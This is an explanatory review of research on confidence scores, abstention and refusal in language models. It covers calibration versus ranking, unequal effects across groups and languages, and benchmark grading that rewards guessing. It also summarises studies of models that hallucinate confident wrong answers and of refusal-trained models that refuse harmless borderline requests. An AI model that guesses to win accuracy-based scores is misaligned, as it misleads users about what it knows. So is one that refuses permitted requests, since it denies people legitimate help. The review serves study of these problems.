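Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. Any threshold lets through either all ten answers or none, so the system can get its error rate below 30 per cent only by staying silent. Score B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97 per cent lets through the seven right answers and stops the three wrong ones. Fisch and colleagues make the same point about a predictor that always reports the average. A program that gave every patient the average risk of lung cancer would be calibrated, but a radiologist could not use it to identify which patients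 to worry about.

Score B's overconfidence does matter if the designer calculates the threshold from costs, or if users see the number and act on it.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts each raw score into a more realistic probability. As long as the curve always rises, it cannot change how the answers are ranked. Grimbly applied it to seven models answering exam questions in 16 African languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer while keeping their error rate as low as it was in English barely changed, at about 7.5 per cent.

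Readers need to check which property a paper means. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" for ranking throughout.

### How the scores compare

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five language models, from small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models to DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The table shows some of the results for the smallest Qwen3 model when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Deg, the agreement score, measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

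| Score | Ranking quality, trivia | ECE, trivia | Ranking quality, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Agreement (Deg) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Stated probability | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

On trivia, the average token probability ranked answers as well as methods that need repeated samples did, with a fraction of the computation. On mathematics, most of the scores ranked answers worse than chance, but the model got only about 2 per cent of the answers right, so there were very few right answers to rank.

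Ou and colleagues conclude that Deg and a related agreement score, EigV, perform best overall on seven measures, three of which at least partly reward calibration. A designer who can recalibrate should give those three less weight, which makes the advantage of agreement over token probability less clear.

In Grimbly, token probability also did better than stated confidence, with a ranking quality of 0.82 versus 0.71 on the English versions of the exam questions and 0.60 versus 0.54 on the African-language versions. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 40 helped agreement little, raising its ranking quality by at most 0.024 in three models.

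These were fairly small models, and stated confidence seems to improve with size. Ou and colleagues found that the stated probabilities of larger models in a family did about 10 per cent better than those of smaller ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 larger commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent would score 0.1875.

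Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its score equals that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't cleanly separate them. Stronger evidence that the two can diverge is that several reasonably accurate models did worse than the guesser.

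#### A test on scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* bases its confidence score on evidence instead of the model's own probabilities. A language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions, typically two to four, and marks the critical ones. A separate model then compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and scores how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts it. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support, and the largest difference in either direction becomes the confidence score. If the strongest support is 0.9 and the strongest contradiction is 0.1, confidence is 0.8. A condition scores close to 0 whether it has no relevant evidence or strong evidence on both sides.

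The researchers tried this with six language models and report that abstention substantially reduces error at moderate coverage. But in their results for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, all six models had higher error rates at 90 and 80 per cent coverage than when they answered everything. Flan-T5's error rate rose from 44 per cent to 45.1 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 46.3 per cent at 80 per cent. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 65, 67.5 and 65.6 per cent. The average error over the whole risk–coverage curve was lower, so the score must have helped at stricter thresholds, but the first fifth of answers it removed were more accurate than average.

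The paper also contains a proof that a stricter threshold cannot raise the error rate if less confident answers are never more accurate on average than more confident ones. That condition evidently did not hold on PubMedQA.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check, the error rate fell from about 60 per cent to about 50 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. But when the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system gave the same default answer every time and scored 100 per cent, while its average performance across the three possible labels was one third. These results imply that every claim in the test had the same correct label, so the improvement is weak evidence that the confidence score works on a normal mix of claims.

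#### Comparing at equal coverage

A system that declines often can look more accurate than one that answers everything, even if its underlying predictions are no better. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares language models with statistical tools that infer voters' race or ethnicity from their names. The language models declined to label some voters and were highly accurate on the rest. When the researchers kept only each statistical tool's most confident labels, matching the number the language model had given, every tool became more accurate. One of them, pyethnicity, then beat Gemini and Qwen. The paper attributes most of the language models' apparent accuracy to abstention.

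### Confident errors

Abstention cannot prevent a wrong answer that gets a high confidence score. Agreement and semantic entropy are particularly prone to this failure because they measure how consistent a model's answers are. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, which gives an entropy of 0.

Stated confidence can fail in a similar way. One question in ConfidenceBench asks for the fifth word of chapter seven of a Harry Potter book. A model that doesn't remember the word should state about 25 per cent. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either near 25 per cent or between 80 and 100. It was severely overconfident on questions like this one and on spatial puzzles. When a model gives so many wrong answers the same high confidence as right ones, any threshold that removes those wrong answers also removes most of the right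 ones.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A single confidence threshold for abstaining may therefore withhold right answers to easy questions and let through wrong answers to hard ones.

Ranking also gets worse on hard questions. On the hardest tenth of Grimbly's English questions, the ranking quality of token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.54, barely better than chance. Much of the score's overall ranking quality therefore comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. A designer whose users mostly ask hard questions should expect much worse ranking than the overall figure.

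### When use differs from calibration

A confidence score may work on the examples used to set it up but fail on the questions users ask. Probes and selection functions are vulnerable because they learn from a particular set of examples. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, point out that training a probe to recognise unanswerable questions requires examples of them, and that a designer cannot foresee all the ways users will leave out information. The activations a probe reads also carry many signals at once, so it is hard to tell what the probe has learned. Xie and colleagues report that entropy thresholds are also brittle when users' questions differ from the examples used to set them.

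To prepare their selector for changes in the data, Fisch and colleagues distort the training data in many ways, such as by altering images, and train the selector to do well across all the distorted versions. In tests on kinds of distortion the selector had not seen, this reduced calibration error by 18 to 25 per cent compared with selection by ordinary confidence, averaged over levels of coverage. The method offers no guarantee for changes that resemble none of the distortions.

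Xie and colleagues look for doubt in the readable working that reasoning models write out before they answer. Models often express doubt there but answer anyway. The researchers compared the working for 400 school mathematics problems with the working for versions that lacked a necessary fact, and compiled 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their system counts these phrases every 250 tokens and stops the model when they become too frequent. The designer sets the threshold using only answerable questions, so that the system wrongly stops on no more than, say, 5 per cent of them.

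The method was tested on 12 models, with the threshold set on one kind of question and applied to others. It saved computation on unanswerable questions, rarely interrupted answerable ones, and worked best in mathematics. The formal limit on wrongful stops assumes that new answerable questions resemble those used to set the threshold, so the evidence that the method works on other kinds of questions comes from these tests, not from the proof.

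### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some of the people it serves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five collections of images and text, in each of which models could learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

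As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But on CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the worst-off group. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group. When the model answered only half the cases, it rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-off group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst group.

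An invented example shows how this happens. Two groups have 100 cases each, and the model gets 80 right in one and 40 in the other. From each group, a threshold removes the 20 least confident answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy in the first group rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. In the second it falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent. Average accuracy still rises, from 60 to 62.5 per cent, so someone who checks only the average will think abstention is working.

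Jones and colleagues proved a general version. They count confidence as positive when an answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If these numbers are spread symmetrically, as in a bell curve, then as the model abstains more often, its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises steadily for groups that start above 50 per cent and falls steadily for groups that start below. In their data, the worst-off groups had disproportionately many confident errors.

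They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. The real models did worse for the worst-off group than the imaginary ones did, so abstention was widening the existing disparity.

#### Remedies

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to make accuracy more equal across groups before the system starts to abstain. They trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-off groups on all five collections. But this training requires labels showing each example's group, which designers often lack.

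Other researchers adjust decisions after an existing model has produced its outputs. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) looks for the most accurate decisions that satisfy limits on both unfairness and abstention. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little data, so abstention can widen the gaps it was supposed to close. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a method that does not abstain merely because a subgroup is small. It decides such cases using the larger group that contains the subgroup, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

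#### Unequal coverage

Jones and colleagues looked at accuracy among answered cases and left open whether groups get answers equally often. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this with 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. Three commercial services picked what the user wanted from a list, and the system passed a request to a person if the top probability was below 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a question about the time with confidence 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

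gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold on 59 per cent of English requests, 36 per cent of Swahili ones and 27 per cent of Javanese ones. In 32 per cent of all Swahili requests, the model picked the right option but the system still passed the request on, compared with 22 per cent in English. Even among requests that a service got right in both languages, English cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average across the three services. ECE would not have revealed the problem in gpt-6-luna, because it was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language.

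Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close the gap. When Yao and colleagues fitted each threshold to an error rate of 5 per cent, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. Machine translation into English cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the original threshold, but English coverage was still higher when all languages had to meet the 5 per cent target.

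Separate thresholds cannot help much where the confidence score ranks answers poorly or the model is often wrong. Both were true of the African languages in Grimbly's study. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, the models could have answered 51 per cent of the questions at their English error rate, instead of under 8 per cent. To answer all the questions at that error rate, they would have had to get more of them right.

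## Language models that say they do not know

A designer can use confidence scores to decide when to withhold a model's answer. A language model can also abstain on its own, by writing "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail, but it often guesses instead. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of OpenAI employee Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

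### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

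Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But developers compare models by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the best policy however small $p$ is. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

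The same four researchers wrote both papers on this subject. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

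A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the examiner sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

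$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is exactly 75 per cent sure, its expected gain from answering is 0.75 points and its expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Giving 1 point for a right answer, $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

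Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores best when it is harsh and a bold model scores best when it is mild. Stating the penalty lets a single model adjust and score best in every case.

One test of the effect of grading used a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows scores without and with this safeguard. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

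| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would drop it. But it raises every net score, whether or not the question states the penalty, so in this case applying the penalty is enough to correct the developer's incentive. Stating the penalty mainly helps the models without the safeguard, which then answer more cautiously, though not cautiously enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

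### Objections to penalised grading

Kalai and colleagues accept that a test with a stated penalty for wrong answers differs from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Their test measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, so a model could pass it and still guess in conversation.

The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, because no single number suits both trivial and dangerous errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a stated penalty allows objective grading even if it was chosen at random. They concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors as equally bad.

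Better search tools would not make the problem go away, because some questions have no answer that a search could find, and ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Models could instead state their confidence and be tested on calibration, which the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam measures in addition to accuracy. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give its user only wrong answers, if it states 0 per cent confidence in each one.

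The argument is weakest on how strongly test scores shape models, because its mathematics shows what the tests reward but not how much the scores influence developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so the pressure to guess can't be overwhelming.

### Have the major tests changed?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests used in popular rankings, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but possibly less than it gives an answer containing factual errors. Kalai and colleagues wanted these established tests to change, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh a few extra tests for hallucination.

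So far, penalties for wrong answers seem to have spread mainly through new tests. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, cites their argument and scores wrong guesses below abstentions. Artificial Analysis reports its results on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Each wrong answer therefore cancels one right answer, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

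The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are 43 and 58 per cent. Out of 100 questions, then, Gemini got about 40 wrong and declined 6, while Claude got about 33 wrong and declined 24. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Gemini leads by about 14 points to 10. With a penalty of 3 points, Claude would lead by about −56 to −67.

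A widely used overall ranking now also penalises hallucination. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience 15 per cent of the total, 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. This weighting can be enough to discourage guessing. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 earns 7.5 of the 15 points. If it guesses on ten of the declined questions and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 55 per cent, but its hallucination rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and its points fall to 7.2.

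### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to find out how models behave when a question has no good answer. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, and covers the six situations already mentioned, from false premises to missing context. Some questions came from search engines or medical exams. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question, which removed facts the model needed. They kept the original versions as answerable controls.

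The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people had labelled. With about one label in eight wrong, small differences between models mean little. The sample also contained replies from only two models, neither a reasoning model.

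The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Developers who train reasoning models typically reward only the right final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average than in versions without the training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where such training is meant to help most. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

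This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since a model gets no reward for noticing that a problem can't be solved. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models got worse at abstaining at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

### Newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Every reasoning model tested was worse at abstaining than at answering, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. Overall, models without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering. Part of this difference could arise because reasoning training improves answers, not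 because it worsens abstention.

The researchers also gave a selection of the questions to people, and analysed the results of 83 of them. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more when they should have abstained. They detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their working, but carried on.

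Commercial models show a similar problem with instructions for robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that can read images, using 6,069 pictures with instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6 per cent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. The paper also reports that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

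Reasoning effort doesn't always have a large effect on abstention. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that raising o4-mini's effort from low to high reduced correct abstention from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent. That is a difference of about seven questions out of roughly 594 unanswerable ones, which could easily be chance.

In the same study, letting models search Wikipedia raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24 per cent on average but lowered correct abstention by 12.8 per cent. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them improved slightly.

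Some new models do abstain well. In Lei and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained on the great majority of questions that called for it, much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. So models of the same generation can differ more than the reasoning-effort comparisons suggest.

### Counting unnecessary abstentions

A model that always abstains has perfect recall, so researchers also need to measure how models treat answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 80 per cent of unanswerable questions and 5 per cent of answerable ones. On a test with 500 of each, it abstains 425 times, and 94 per cent of those abstentions are appropriate. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, its precision drops to 46 per cent.

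The false abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, avoids this problem. It was 5 per cent in both cases. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a way to measure it. Eight models get the same multiple-choice questions in two versions, each with an option to abstain. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Abstaining on the first version is a false abstention, and picking any answer on the second is a false commitment. A model that always abstains would score zero on the first version and 100 per cent on the second.

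However, a false abstention isn't always unnecessary, because the model might have answered wrongly. Researchers can check by making it answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure, its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent and wrong ones from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. About 9 per cent of the abstentions it gave up had therefore been unnecessary, and the rest had prevented wrong answers. Abstaining was still better overall if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

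A higher abstention rate is therefore not an improvement by itself. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models without search, Hermes3-3B had the highest rate of correct abstention, at 60.8 per cent, but it answered only 35 per cent of the answerable questions correctly. o4-mini had a correct abstention rate of 52.3 per cent and answered 62.5 per cent of the answerable questions correctly. Since the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, o4-mini handled more questions correctly overall. Similarly, in one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. It can hardly know many of the facts in a test that much larger models do badly on, so it must be declining most of the questions.

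### Rewarding abstention

Developers can train models with partial credit for abstaining. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for a right answer, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with $c$ between 0 and 1. This is the open rubric's scoring with $c$ in place of $t$, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $c$.

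In practice, standard training methods can fail badly with this reward. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of problems early in training and gets 0.4 for abstaining. Abstaining brings twice the average reward of trying, so the model shifts towards abstaining on everything. Soon it gives almost no right answers for training to reinforce, so it gets stuck. Arora and colleagues proved that the learning signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain. In one of their experiments, a small Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

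Their method, GracefulRL, avoids this by maximising

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success on a problem and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so there is always pressure to keep trying.

The effect is easiest to see when every attempt at a problem has the same chance $q$ of success. The formula's value is then highest if the model always tries when $q$ is at least $c$, and tries a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time when $q$ is lower. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the model would still try a quarter of the time, which leaves some right answers to learn from.

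Arora and colleagues trained a single model to work at five levels of caution, set by a sentence in the prompt. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, switching the larger model from always attempting an answer to the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, so about 3 of every 73 extra abstentions replaced a right answer.

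That is a good trade if errors do serious harm, but the model originally solved at most 21 per cent of the problems, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers.

All AIME problems have answers, so this result shows a model recognising its own limits rather than faulty questions. On AbstentionBench, which was not used in training, the cautious setting had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.677, against 0.590 for a standard Qwen3 model of similar size. In Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, rewarding safe play raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent, as well as cutting errors from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent.

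Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward to reduce the wasted reasoning they had observed. It credits the model for the right outcome, whether an answer or an abstention, and subtracts a penalty for continuing to reason after the model has noticed missing information. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the penalty is proportional to $(n-k)/n$. Across four models, correct abstention rose by 17.5 percentage points and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. With a plain penalty for length, accuracy fell by 9 points. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two collections, so the gain may be smaller on other material.

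### Learning from a prompted copy

Another approach uses what a model can already do when somebody reminds it that abstaining is allowed. In Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, the training material is a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, which leaves out the initial price per minute. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 attempts at the problem without any special instructions.
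2. A frozen copy of the model, told to answer if it can and abstain if it can't, reads each attempt and gives its own probabilities for every next token.
3. The training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.
4. The process repeats ten times.

Nobody has to supply an answer or label the problem as unanswerable. Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. The table shows correct abstention on unanswerable questions, correct answers on answerable ones, and the false abstention rate.

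| Model | Correct abstention | Correct answers | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the instruction only | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

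For Qwen3-4B, training raises correct abstention by 39.1 points and lowers correct answers by 3.5 points. The new false abstentions seem to have replaced right answers rather than wrong ones, because the share of answerable questions with neither a right answer nor an abstention hardly changed.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If fewer than about 8 per cent of a service's questions were unanswerable, the trained model would handle fewer questions correctly overall than the original. The trained model could still be the better choice if wrong answers do more damage than missing ones.

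The simple instruction also works well without any training. It gives Qwen3-4B 27.8 of the 39.1 points and lowers correct answers by only 0.3 points. Training adds the remaining 11.3 points but lowers correct answers by a further 3.2 points.

The missing fact seems to be what the model learns from. When Li and Gu put the initial price back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention didn't improve. But the choice of example also matters a great deal. Training Qwen3-4B on six other unanswerable problems gave overall accuracies from 66.7 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 86.6 for the payphone problem and 66.9 before training. Two of the six barely helped or made no difference, and two others raised false abstention to more than 6 per cent.

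These training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger and may respond differently to the same training. Lim and colleagues found that abstention and safety refusal are distinct but linked inside models, so changing one can weaken the other. Developers who change how readily a model abstains should therefore also check how it handles harmful requests.

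## Training a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Refusal training works well on openly harmful requests, but it also makes models refuse borderline ones. A model can learn to react to alarming words or apparent intent instead of the harm its answer would do.

### How refusal training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model example requests together with the replies it should produce. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, and add ordinary requests with helpful replies so that the model stays useful. Training then minimises

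$$L=\alpha L_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each loss is higher the less probable the model finds the example replies. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing matters relative to helping.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then replied safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but all three also refused more than 20 per cent of the borderline requests in XSTest. The two refusal rates rose together during training. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily reached about 10 per cent.

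### Learning the wrong cues

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless language. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training a model to refuse the request also links "can you help me" and "create a video" to refusal.

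To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything. It refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten requests before training and 71.4 per cent after training with $\alpha=0.2$. The trained model refused 45.4 per cent of vaguer versions that left out details such as the filing cabinet, so refusals were more common when a harmless request was closer to a harmful training example.

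The wording of the refusals matters too. Most begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of the same models on different versions of these replies. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered requests from two borderline sets (XSTest and OKTest) and two harmful sets (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

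| Replies to harmful requests in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

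Removing the stock sentence raised the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 39 to 71 per cent. A friendly opening lowered that share almost as much as an apology did, which suggests that the problem is repeating one opening, whatever its wording. The model can learn to produce that opening whenever certain words appear. To learn to give a reason that names the act, such as counterfeiting money, it has to consider what the user wants. However, the change also raised the share of MaliciousInstruct requests the model answered from 2 to 6 per cent.

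Kim and Kim also added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88 per cent after training without stock refusals. The effect of the word was less clear for "money", because the model answered fewer harmless requests about money whichever word the researchers chose.

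### How harmful examples affect borderline ones

Developers can add borderline requests with helpful replies to the training data, but the model may still refuse similar requests. To find out why, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*) examined the model's activations and how training changes the model.

Llama-2-7B-Chat processes text in a series of 32 layers. The researchers plotted the model's activations for harmful and borderline requests. At layer 13 the two kinds formed distinguishable groups, but in deeper layers they increasingly overlapped. The model therefore seems to tell them apart partway through and then treat them more alike. This evidence is not conclusive, because the plots reduce thousands of activation values to a simple picture, and groups that overlap there may still differ in ways it doesn't show.

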